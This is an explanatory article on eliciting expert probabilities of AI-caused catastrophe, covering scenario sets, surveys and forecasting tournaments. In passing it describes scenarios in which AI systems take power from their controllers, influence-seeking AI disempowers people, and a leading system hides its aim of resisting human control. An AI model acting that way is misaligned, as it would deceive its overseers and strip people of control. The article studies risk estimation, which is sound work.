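# Eliciting catastrophe probabilities from experts who agree on scenarios but not on numbers

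## Background: experts, scenarios and probabilities of catastrophe

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for getting a probability, or a range of probabilities, from people who know a subject well. Engineers and scientists use it for quantities they can't measure directly, such as how often a nuclear reactor will fail or how strong an earthquake a site must withstand. Surveys of AI specialists about the future of their field go back to at least 2009. Several research groups now ask these specialists and other forecasters how likely AI is to cause a global disaster. People who agree about what could go wrong can still assign it very different probabilities.

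In a hypothetical panel, five experts, A to E, read a list of AI disasters: a pathogen designed with an AI system's help, a nuclear exchange set off by automated decisions, a collapse of supply chains after AI-run cyberattacks, and AI systems that take power from the people meant to control them. All five accept every item as plausible, meaning only that nothing they know rules it out. The organiser then asks for the probability that AI will, by the end of 2100, cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of all people die within five years. A answers 0.01%, B 0.1%, C 1%, D 5% and E 25%.

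### What the five numbers mean

A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly a person expects an event. C's 1% means that C expects the catastrophe about as strongly as drawing the only red ball from an urn of 100 balls. The rules of probability apply to each expert's probabilities separately, so they don't require C to agree with B. They do require C to give 99% to there being no such catastrophe, and never to give an event a higher probability than a wider event that contains it.

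Researchers who publish probabilities of catastrophe usually say that the numbers are subjective. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) do so in the title of their paper on a 2022 forecasting tournament, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) warn that their averages summarise expert belief and are not calibrated real-world frequencies. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls his figure a "highly-unstable, subjective estimate".

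An expert can express the same belief as a probability or as odds. Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not, so 25% becomes 0.25/0.75, or 1 to 3.

| Expert | Probability | One chance in | Odds | Base-10 logarithm of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01% | 10,000 | 1 to 9,999 | −4.00 |
| B | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 to 999 | −3.00 |
| C | 1% | 100 | 1 to 99 | −2.00 |
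| D | 5% | 20 | 1 to 19 | −1.30 |
| E | 25% | 4 | 1 to 3 | −0.60 |

The same probability may seem larger or smaller to a reader depending on how it is written. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* remarked that a 0.1% chance of extinction feels like a low estimate and a 1 in 1,000 chance like a high one.

The panel's median, the middle of the five answers, is C's 1%. Its mean, the sum divided by five, is 6.2%, which is higher than four of the five answers. E's answer accounts for 80% of the mean. If E moved from 25% to 50%, the mean would rise to 11.2% and the median would not change. If A moved from 0.01% to one in a billion, neither would change noticeably, although A's probability would have fallen by a factor of 100,000. Choosing a figure to represent the panel is a problem of pooling, which means combining several people's probabilities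 into one.

### Why factors of ten

A, B and C all give probabilities of no more than 1%. A's and C's estimates differ by less than one percentage point, but C's is a hundred times A's, and that ratio matters for decisions. Ten per cent of the world's population is roughly 800 million people, so a programme that halved the risk would save 40,000 lives in expectation under A's estimate and 4 million under C's. A finance ministry could reasonably reject the programme if it accepted A's estimate and spend heavily on it if it accepted C's.

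The logarithms in the table show that difference. A number's base-10 logarithm is the power to which one raises 10 to get it, so adding one to the logarithm multiplies the probability by ten. The logarithms for A and C differ by 2. Those for D and E differ by only 0.7, because E's probability is just five times D's, even though the 20-point gap between them makes up most of the panel's range in percentage points. The whole panel spans 24.99 percentage points, or 3.4 factors of ten, since E's probability is 2,500 times A's. B, C and D alone span 1.7 factors of ten, though less than 5 percentage points.

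The choice of measure also affects how much the experts appear to converge. Suppose E hears the others' views and lowers their estimate to 15%. The spread in percentage points falls by two fifths, but the spread in factors of ten falls only from 3.4 to 3.2. Reporting only the first figure would make the panel look far more persuadable than it was.

Taking logarithms of probabilities hides differences near certainty. On a log scale, 90% and 99% are almost the same, but their odds, 9 to 1 and 99 to 1, differ by a factor of eleven. Zero also has no logarithm, which is a practical problem because some people do answer zero. Seven of the 163 forecasts of AI extinction risk in one tournament dataset were exactly zero, and *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of how far apart those forecasts lay, had to leave them out. An expert who answers zero is infinitely far from A on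 this scale, so dropping that expert makes the group look more united than it is.

### Why nobody can look the number up

For some disasters, the historical record provides a starting estimate. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) counted four natural pandemics in the past hundred years that killed more than a million people: COVID-19, HIV/AIDS, the Hong Kong flu and the influenza of 1957–58. Four in a hundred years suggests a yearly chance of 4%, and the chance of at least one in ten years is then 1 − (1 − 0.04)^10, or 33.5%. The hundred-year window just misses the Spanish flu of 1918–1920. Extending it back to 1918 gives five pandemics in about 106 years and a ten-year chance of 38%. This raises the estimate by about a seventh, far less than the 2,500-fold gap between A and E.

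No such count exists for the panel's catastrophe. It is unclear whether any event in recorded history killed a tenth of humanity within five years. The Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's people, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out, but over several decades. Neither event had a cause much like AI.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that natural extinction in the next hundred years is unlikely, because nature has changed little in 10,000 years and has not wiped people out in that time. If the yearly risk had been a constant 0.03%, humanity would have had only a 5% chance of surviving those 10,000 years, so higher rates are hard to believe. The same reasoning is of little use for powerful AI, which has existed for a few years at most. Ten years without a catastrophe would make only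 yearly risks above about 26% equally hard to believe. E, the most worried member of the panel, gives a probability of 25% by 2100, which works out to less than 0.4% a year, far below that threshold. *ARCHES* also separates natural from human causes, arguing that if people did die out within a century, human activity would almost certainly have set the event in motion.

Experts also cannot improve their judgment by practice. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes slow feedback on accuracy and a lack of good proxies for long-run outcomes. A weather forecaster learns by the next morning whether it rained, but the wait to check a forecast about 2100 is longer than most careers. Decisions about safety spending cannot wait that long, so the remaining option is to ask people for their estimates.

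### Whom researchers ask

Researchers choose domain experts for their knowledge of the subject, but selection varies between studies, so "expert opinion" can come from quite different groups of people. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. They caution that their respondents are experts in AI research and may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical forces that shape the technology. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) runs monthly surveys of experts who include economists as well as computer scientists and technologists. For the 2022 tournament, two analysts sorted applicants by publications and work history, and a third rater helped settle disagreements. About 42% of that tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement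 with a long-standing interest in existential risk, compared with 9% of its superforecasters.

Researchers choose superforecasters for their record of accurate forecasts, whatever their profession. LEAP admits those who finished in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament or were highly accurate on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Most of the questions they forecast resolved within two years, and many were about politics and economics. Their record shows skill with probabilities and evidence, but it is unclear whether that skill extends to events as far off as 2100 or to events without precedent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues concede that even skilled forecasters have limits on such questions.

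Some studies also survey members of the public. These respondents are not assumed to have special knowledge, but their answers show how much specialists' views differ from those of the people who would bear the risk. LEAP puts many of the same questions to all three groups.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The invented panel's members all answered the same question, but real studies differ in the harm, date and assumed cause they cover, and researchers use the word "catastrophe" for events of very different sizes. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a usable catastrophe probability needs a defined event, a setting in which people deploy the AI, a time period, and the evidence and assumptions behind the number.

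The lowest thresholds are set in deaths or money. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a report on one LEAP survey, includes a "major harm event" of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasons between rounds. They called a harm catastrophic if it caused at least 1 million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy.

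The questions in the 2022 tournament, which Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe in a summary of its AI results, concerned far more severe outcomes than these. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that they split existential catastrophe into two questions. One was about the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and the other was about extinction, which the organisers defined to include any fall in the population below 5,000.

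"Existential catastrophe" is harder to define. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, rejects the simple proposal that it means human extinction, partly because humanity will inevitably die out at some time. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the field, reports a definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that avoids this problem by specifying "premature" extinction and also includes the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential for desirable development. Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which large numbers of people could survive. The surveys of AI authors also include outcomes other than extinction. Their preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), gives three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent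 and severe disempowerment of the human species".

A definition in terms of lost potential is hard to turn into a forecasting question because nobody can say what observation would settle it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together people who disagreed about the danger. The organisers wanted to stay close to Ord's definition but could not find satisfactory criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia", so they settled on extinction or a measurable collapse lasting a million years.

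| Source | Term | What counts | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP survey | Major harm event | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation | 2030 |
| Hadshar, 2022 tournament | Catastrophe | More than 10% of humans die within five years | 2030, 2050, 2100 |
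| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP survey | Catastrophe | Over a tenth of those living when a five-year period begins are dead when it closes | 2030, 2050, 2100 |
| Hadshar, 2022 tournament | Extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people remain | 2030, 2050, 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, adversarial collaboration | Existential catastrophe | Extinction, or a million years with world output below $1 trillion a year or a population below 1 million | Beginning before 2100 |
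| Grace and colleagues | Extinction or disempowerment | Human extinction, or a loss of power that is similarly permanent and severe | No date in two versions, 100 years in the third |
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe | Destruction of humanity's long-term potential, after AI systems permanently disempower nearly everyone | 2070 |

The thresholds in these rows differ widely. The tournament's threshold, a tenth of humanity, is about 800 times the lowest death toll that Saeri and colleagues call catastrophic, and they give this gap as a reason their probabilities are hard to compare with the tournament's. A loss of $100 billion counts as catastrophic in their study but as a "major harm event" in the LEAP survey. For comparison, Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. A single threshold can also group harms of unequal severity. Saeri and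 colleagues place an authoritarian regime that nobody can ever remove at the same level as 1 million deaths, but concede that it may belong nearer to 100 million.

Some of the definitions each cover outcomes that the other excludes. A war that killed a fifth of humanity and left the survivors to rebuild would meet the tournament's test for catastrophe but need not be existential in Carlsmith's sense. If AI systems took permanent control of governments and resources while billions of people lived on in comfort, Carlsmith could count that as an existential catastrophe, and respondents to Grace and colleagues could count it as disempowerment. The tournament's two tests and the collaboration's definition would exclude it. An expert who answers 5% to the tournament's question and another who answers 5% to Carlsmith's may therefore have entirely different futures in mind.

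Estimates are also hard to compare when they cover different periods or assume different conditions. If C's 1% risk were spread evenly over the years to 2100, it would be about 0.07% for any five-year period. A five-year figure from one study can therefore look reassuring beside an end-of-century figure from another, even when both imply the same yearly risk. An even spread is doubtful, though, for a technology that changes this fast. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how good or bad the long-run effects would be, assuming that machines will at some point outperform people at every task. The answers leave out respondents' doubts about whether such machines will ever exist.

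Hadshar and the institute therefore warn against directly comparing the tournament's forecasts with Ord's estimates, which use a broader definition and a horizon of 2120. If one event contains the other and the dates and assumptions match, a person's probability for the narrower event cannot exceed their probability for the wider one. Logic alone supports no other comparison, and this one gives no factor for converting one study's percentages into another's.

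## What it means for experts to agree on a set of scenarios

An organiser who hears A to E accept every disaster on the list could report that the panel agrees on the scenarios. That report might mean any of four things:

- Possibility: no expert rules out any scenario on the list.
- Completeness: the list covers all, or nearly all, of the ways the catastrophe could happen.
- Ranking: the experts put the scenarios in the same order of likelihood.
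- Probability: the experts give each scenario roughly the same number.

Suppose B, whose total is 0.1%, and E, whose total is 25%, each divide their total among the four disasters and a fifth entry for everything else.

| Cause of the catastrophe | B | E | E's figure divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen designed with an AI system's help | 0.04% | 3% | 75 |
| Nuclear exchange set off by automated decisions | 0.03% | 1% | 33 |
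| Supply-chain collapse after AI-run cyberattacks | 0.015% | 0.5% | 33 |
| AI systems that take power | 0.005% | 12.5% | 2,500 |
| Anything else | 0.01% | 8% | 800 |
| Total | 0.1% | 25% | 250 |

B and E can both call all four disasters plausible, but they agree on little else. B thinks the list accounts for 90% of the risk and might call it nearly complete. E thinks it accounts for 68% and would want to look for more scenarios. B ranks the pathogen first and an AI takeover last, while E ranks the takeover first. Their numbers for the takeover differ ten times as much as their totals do.

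Experts can agree that a scenario is plausible and still disagree widely about its probability, because "plausible" excludes only very low probabilities. If the panel calls anything above one in a million plausible, two experts who both accept a scenario can give it probabilities that differ by a factor of almost a million.

Experts can also agree on a ranking but disagree on the probabilities. If one expert's probabilities were all a hundredth of another's, the two would still rank the scenarios identically, so the order in which Saeri and colleagues' Delphi panel placed 24 AI risks needs to be checked separately from the probabilities behind it. Conversely, experts can disagree on the order when their probabilities are too close for the difference to matter much. For example, one might give two scenarios 2.0% and 2.1%, and another might give them 2.1% and 2.0%.

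### How planners build a scenario set

Scenario planners want a few contrasting stories that a government or company can use to test its plans. The UK Government Office for Science describes a typical procedure in *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), a set it first drafted in 2023 with advice from more than 70 experts.

The team began with the drivers of change. Some seemed fairly certain, such as further gains in capability over the next few years, and the team included these in the background of every scenario. Workshops and desk research also produced 27 factors that were important and uncertain, which the team grouped into five "critical uncertainties": capability, ownership and access, safety, level of use, and geopolitics.

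For each uncertainty, the team then described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. For capability, the extremes were gradual improvement and an early form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs at least as well as people on most cognitive tasks. Two outcomes for each of five uncertainties give 32 combinations. Using a technique called morphological analysis, the team checked every outcome against every other and removed combinations that made no sense together. Thirteen were left. Experts voted to help choose five of them, and the team wrote each one as a story running from the present to 2030.

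GO-Science wanted scenarios that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting", so the vote did not measure likelihood. An expert could reasonably prefer a future with a 2% chance to a less interesting one with a 30% chance. The team also deliberately left out largely benign futures because they make poor tests of policy. It stressed that better futures were still plausible, so the list cannot cover every plausible future.

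The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, followed a similar route between August 2024 and April 2025. CFG began with 25 parameters, cut them to nine and treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 combinations. Rejecting a single pair of answers removes a quarter of these. CFG rejected, for example, any future with an escalating AI race between the United States and China but no automation of AI research. It also dropped futures in which powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it thought the ones with misuse mattered more for policy and it wanted a manageable number of scenarios. CFG did not think the futures without misuse were unlikely, so a scenario's absence from the set is not a sign of low probability.

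GO-Science defined "plausible" for its five scenarios to mean that the experts it spoke to "generally felt these scenarios could happen". This is the possibility claim, slightly weakened by "generally". A research company also showed the scenarios to 32 members of the public, who found some more believable than others. They saw the one in which AI disrupts the workforce as inevitable and were divided over the one in which AI disappoints.

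### Two sets from 2026

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, set out four classes of AI progress for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises its member countries on economic policy:

- Progress Stalls: the best systems stay at about their level of late 2025.
- Progress Slows: AI assistants quickly finish well-defined tasks that would take a person hours or days.
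- Progress Continues: AI systems do many professional digital tasks that would take a person a month.
- Progress Accelerates: AI systems match or surpass people in most or all abilities.

The paper scores each class from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, with 5 as roughly human level, and adds two variants per class, the most extreme of which is superintelligence. Its evidence comes from published research, extrapolated trends and interviews with nine experts in computer science and robotics, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The interviewers asked eight questions, including what performance each expert expected by 2030 and on what evidence, but did not ask for a probability. The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures then reviewed the scenarios.

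Hobbs and colleagues conclude that all four classes are plausible because the evidence is too weak to discount any of them. They add that the consulted experts' views fit this assessment, but their fuller account describes less agreement. The performance the experts expected by 2030 matched Progress Slows and Progress Continues. All of the experts thought a wide range of outcomes plausible, but Hobbs and colleagues report only that "some experts" considered the two extremes plausible, a halt and a leap to human level or beyond. Others doubted that AI would reach human level even over decades. An expert can doubt an outcome and still consider it plausible, so all nine may have considered all four classes plausible, but the paper doesn't report how many did.

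The paper assigns no probabilities, citing the uncertainty, and says that its set of scenarios is not exhaustive. A reader can infer a rough ranking by likelihood, with the two middle classes above the two extremes, but not whether Progress Accelerates should get 2% or 30%.

Four months later, GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced the UK's earlier set. The team kept the earlier method, made the effect on jobs a sixth critical uncertainty and rewrote every story. Officials from across government took part in workshops, and 16 named outside experts reviewed or advised on the work. The five scenarios fall into three levels of capability:

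- Slow Burn: progress slows, organisations adopt AI cautiously, and security measures contain most harms.
- Open Frontier: capability is the same as in Slow Burn, but freely downloadable models nearly match the best ones and misuse spreads.
- Augmented Growth: AI can do most of what a remote worker does, people stay involved in most tasks, and the economy booms.
- Transformation Economy: capability is again at the level of a remote worker, but AI displaces many office workers and most of the profits go abroad.
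- Take-Off: AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the leading system hides its aim of resisting human control.

Only Take-Off comes close to the catastrophe in the panel's question. Its outlook to 2040 includes a threat to humanity's existence as the most extreme case.

GO-Science treats the likelihood of each scenario as out of scope. It argues that calculating probabilities cannot remove the uncertainty when even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. Climate scientists have long disputed this position in relation to their own scenarios. Assigning probabilities would also be difficult in practice because the five scenarios can overlap or turn into one another, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100%.

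Users of the scenarios still have to decide which ones to plan for. When the UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted them, it took advanced AI as given and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It judged that the useful question for the health service was how to deploy and govern such systems. In that exercise, it gave no weight to Slow Burn or Open Frontier, although GO-Science had presented both as plausible.

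### Whether separate exercises arrive at the same set

CFG's *The future of AI* contains five scenarios, each with two endings. The table sorts these scenarios, the two UK sets and the OECD's classes by the pace of AI progress.

| Set | Slow or no progress | Steady progress | Rapid progress | What else varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GO-Science, 2025 | AI Disappoints | AI "Wild West"; AI Disrupts the Workforce | Unpredictable Advanced AI; Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Access, safety, use, global cooperation |
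| CFG | Plateau | Big AI | Diplomacy; Arms Race; Take-off | How concentrated development is, treaties, conflict |
| Hobbs and colleagues | Progress Stalls; Progress Slows | Progress Continues | Progress Accelerates | Mix of abilities only |
| GO-Science, 2026 | Slow Burn; Open Frontier | Augmented Growth; Transformation Economy | Take-Off | Access, security, adoption, jobs, global cooperation |

The sets are similar because each has a slower, a steady and a faster future. This agreement is easy to reach, since a trend can only slow down, hold steady or speed up, and even planners who knew nothing about AI could produce the same three scenarios.

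The sets differ more in the last column. CFG's stories depend on who controls the technology and whether governments sign a treaty or go to war. The OECD's classes describe what AI systems can do, but not whether anyone is harmed. Experts could accept all four of those classes, and even agree on their probabilities, without saying anything about catastrophe. To derive a probability of catastrophe, each expert would also need to estimate how likely catastrophe is within each class.

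The two 2026 sets also conflict at the low end. Hobbs and colleagues consider a plateau at roughly late-2025 capability plausible, while GO-Science's lowest capability score still means systems "substantially more capable than those available today". Timing explains much of this difference. Their OECD analysis used information up to October 2025, whereas GO-Science could cite later figures from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. By METR's measure, the length of software task that the best models complete about half the time rose from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. By the summer of 2026, progress could no longer stop at the October 2025 level, though it could still plateau later.

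Even GO-Science revised its own earlier list. It turned AI Disappoints into Slow Burn because it decided that AI was unlikely to "conclusively disappoint". It turned Wild West into Open Frontier, cutting the scenario's capability score from 3 to 1, and merged the two most advanced futures into Take-Off. It also added a new scenario, Augmented Growth, to balance risks with opportunities. GO-Science made some of these changes because of new evidence and others because of what it wanted the set to do.

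The scenario sets resemble each other partly because some of the same people worked on them. Dexter Docherty, an author of the OECD paper, had advised both the UK's first exercise and CFG. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, also advised CFG, and GO-Science thanks him among its outside experts in 2026. Nick Jennings of Loughborough University advised the UK's first exercise and gave the OECD an interview. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence contributed to CFG's scenarios and to the 2026 UK set. At least four people, including Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, advised on both UK sets.

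The teams also read one another's work. CFG says the first UK set, which appeared while its own project was under way, further validated its choice of morphological analysis. GO-Science lists the OECD paper among its references, and the two describe their fastest futures with an identical fifteen-word clause about robots handling "complex tasks in dynamic real-world environments". Hobbs and colleagues thank the writing team of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that Bengio chairs. The OECD says the paper contributed to the report's 2026 edition, which GO-Science also cites. The similarity of the four sets is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if the teams had worked independently.

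The rules for admitting a scenario also make it easier for experts to agree on a set. CFG's first draft assumed that an AI arms race would end in acute conflict. Some reviewers expected a long standoff instead, so CFG wrote both endings. That is a sensible way to prepare policymakers for either outcome, but it means that experts can all endorse the set while still disagreeing about which ending to expect. Hobbs and colleagues' test is similarly generous, since it keeps a scenario unless the evidence is strong enough to discount it.

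Whether a scenario makes the list can depend heavily on how many experts must defend it. Suppose nine experts judge independently, and each has a 20% chance of defending a particular scenario. The scenario has an 87% chance (1 − 0.8^9) of being included if one defender is enough, but only a 2% chance if a majority must defend it. With 20 experts, the chance under the one-defender rule rises to 99%, so consulting more people under that rule makes a scenario's presence on the list less informative.

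### What happened when researchers put numbers on a shared list

In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) asked specialists for the probabilities that scenario planners leave out. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had already led to an existential catastrophe, then divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option. Their answers were therefore conditional probabilities, meaning probabilities of one event assuming another has happened.

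The five scenarios were the best known at the time:

- "Superintelligence": a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Influence-seeking AI: training accidentally produces many systems that seek influence, and people permanently lose theirs.
- Easily measured goals: AI systems pursue targets that are simple to measure instead of what people care about, and people lose some of their influence for good.
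- War: developments in AI make a human conflict catastrophic.
- Misuse: people deliberately use AI to cause the catastrophe.

Few of the researchers seem to have thought the five scenarios about equally likely, even though the median answers for each were all between 10% and 12.5%. Almost two thirds gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Group figures can hide this kind of split. If one person answers 70% and 10% for two scenarios and another answers 10% and 70%, both scenarios average 40%, which neither person believes. A summary for the Alignment Newsletter, posted under the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, also contrasted the similar group figures with the strong opinions of individuals.

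Clarke and colleagues also measured how far the average respondent's answer lay from the mean, and found a distance of 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. If the respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option, the distance would have been about 28 points, so the actual disagreement was between a third and two thirds of that extreme.

The typical respondent also thought that the five most discussed scenarios missed about a fifth of the risk. "Other" had a median of 20%, the highest of all the options, and most of the additional scenarios that respondents described had no public write-up.

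Because respondents had to assume that a catastrophe occurred, the survey didn't measure the largest source of disagreement in the invented panel, which is the total probability of catastrophe. The middle half of respondents gave the "Superintelligence" scenario between 5% and 20%, a factor of only four. Suppose B, whose total is 0.1%, chose 5%, and E, whose total is 25%, chose 20%. B's unconditional probability for the scenario would be 0.005% and E's would be 5%, a 1,000-fold difference. A factor of 250 comes from their totals and only a factor of four from the shares they gave the scenario.

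The survey has weaknesses. The median respondent rated their own confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. One commenter pointed out that the definition seemed to include a nuclear war that well-designed AI would have prevented if someone had built it in time, and a respondent recalled being unsure whether to count such cases. The researchers acknowledge that the scenarios may not have been mutually exclusive, and they ask readers to treat the results as signposts. Opinions were also changing, as 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for "Superintelligence" since entering the field. Confusion over the wording probably added to the spread, but it seems unlikely to explain why some answers were 70% and others were below 10%. The figures are best read as history, since they predate ChatGPT and may not match how the same people would rank the scenarios today.

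No published study appears to have collected one group's judgments of both which scenarios are plausible and how probable each one is. Hobbs and colleagues discussed plausibility without collecting numbers, and Clarke and colleagues collected numbers without asking about plausibility. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of both kinds of work, gives a partial example from a 2025 survey by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Experts estimated the probability that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous mathematics problems, by 2040. A quarter of them gave 81% and another quarter gave 30%. Both groups thought the event possible, but their odds differed by a factor of ten.

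The nearest equivalent for catastrophe is the tournament data behind *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*. Only seven of the forecasts of extinction from AI were zero, and the other 96% implied that extinction was possible. But these forecasts covered a single outcome, not the different ways it could happen. A direct test would give experts a list of scenarios and have each expert mark the ones they rule out and estimate how much of the risk the list misses, before giving a probability for each scenario.

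## Whether discussion brings the probabilities closer together

If B and E differ only because each has read things the other hasn't, a few weeks of conversation should bring B's 0.1% and E's 25% closer together. If they still differ after hearing each other out, more meetings will probably achieve little. Since 2022, researchers have had people discuss AI risk in three sizeable projects: a tournament, a collaboration between opponents and a Delphi study.

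Convergence means that the answers are less spread out in the last round than in the first. It is easily confused with a smaller gap between two camps, which can occur even when the overall spread grows. Suppose two sceptics both answer 1% and two worried experts both answer 10%. After a debate, each camp has one member at 0.1% and one at 10%. Both camps now have a median of 5.05%, so there is no gap between their medians, but the highest answer is now 100 times the lowest, up from 10 times before the debate.

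### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The experts worked on AI, nuclear, biological or climate risks, or on existential risk in general. According to Astral Codex Ten, the organisers hoped that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce good predictions that both groups could accept.

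The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed the questions in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and could revise their answers. In the third stage, the organisers mixed the teams so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other. In the fourth, each team read another team's written reasoning before its members settled their final forecasts. Prize money gave participants a reason to be accurate and to write explanations that would persuade others.

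These were the median answers on AI:

| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts | Gap in percentage points | Experts' median divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.02 | 200 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 1.1 | 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 | 8 |
| Death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 9.9 | 6 |

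Karger and colleagues report that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. The participants who worried most about AI also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts, so the discussion had apparently not given them an accurate picture of what everyone else believed.

The eightfold gap between the medians for 2100 is small compared with the spread inside each group. Among the 88 superforecasters who answered that question, the highest probability of extinction was 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. One or two eccentric answers can produce a range that wide, but the 29 AI experts also disagreed widely. Apart from two outliers, their answers were spread fairly evenly from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty, a thousandfold range. The 15 specialists in general existential risk agreed most closely, but their answers still differed by a factor of 10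 to 100.

Specialists did not reliably agree more closely on their own subject. The 14 nuclear specialists were slightly further apart on extinction from nuclear war than on extinction from AI, though with so few people the difference may be chance. Across the groups, answers about AI tended to be more scattered than answers about other causes. All of these figures describe final answers, so they show that a great deal of disagreement remained after the tournament, but not how much there was at the start.

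### Why near dates are more disputed than far ones

The two groups' medians are closer for 2030 than for 2100 in percentage points but further apart as a ratio, even though people presumably know more about 2030. The 2030 medians differ by only 0.02 percentage points, but one is 200 times the other, compared with 8 times for 2100. Relative disagreement within the groups was also greater for 2030. The AI experts' answers for 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude, and the middle half of the superforecasters' answers generally covered a wider range for 2030 than for 2100. In the first stage, one superforecaster gave extinction by 2030 a probability of 21.9%, while the group's median was one in a million.

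Much of the gap between the 2030 forecasts comes from timing, because a forecast for 2030 depends on how soon the danger from AI will arrive as well as how great it will be. If each group's medians are treated as one person's answers, the superforecaster places about 1/3,800 of the century's extinction risk before the end of 2030, and the AI expert places about 1/150 there. They differ by a factor of 8 on the total risk and by a factor of 25 on the share that comes by 2030, which multiply to a factor of 200 for the 2030 forecast. If both had expected a small, constant risk each year, the ratio between their forecasts would have been about the same at every date.

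Probabilities also can't exceed 100%, so someone who already gives 60% for 2050 can't double it for 2100, while someone at 0.01% can multiply it a hundredfold. Later dates therefore bring the worried forecasters' numbers closer to everyone else's, even if their views are no closer.

The tournament also asked for forecasts of AI developments over the next few years. The experts and superforecasters agreed on many of these. This disappointed the organisers, because if both sides expect the same events by 2030, seeing them happen will do little to show which side is right about 2100.

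Lack of time may explain why the participants' probabilities did not converge. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suggested that many participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction and might not have absorbed them in a couple of months of discussion that also covered a dozen other questions. The organisers' next project tested that suggestion.

### Eight weeks on AI alone

The institute's follow-up was an adversarial collaboration that took place in April and May 2023 and dealt only with AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues discuss it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* and in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, an article published in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

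The organisers recruited 22 people because they disagreed. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by people in the wider effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

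Both sides estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or the million-year collapse described earlier.

| | Sceptics' median | Concerned median | Gap in percentage points | Ratio | Gap in factors of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10% | 25% | 24.9 | 250 | 2.40 |
| End | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 | 167 | 2.22 |

The gap fell by a fifth in percentage points but by only 7% on a logarithmic scale. The concerned group fell by 5 points and the sceptics rose by 0.02, so almost all the movement in percentage points came from the concerned group. On the logarithmic scale, the sceptics' rise makes up 45% of the movement.

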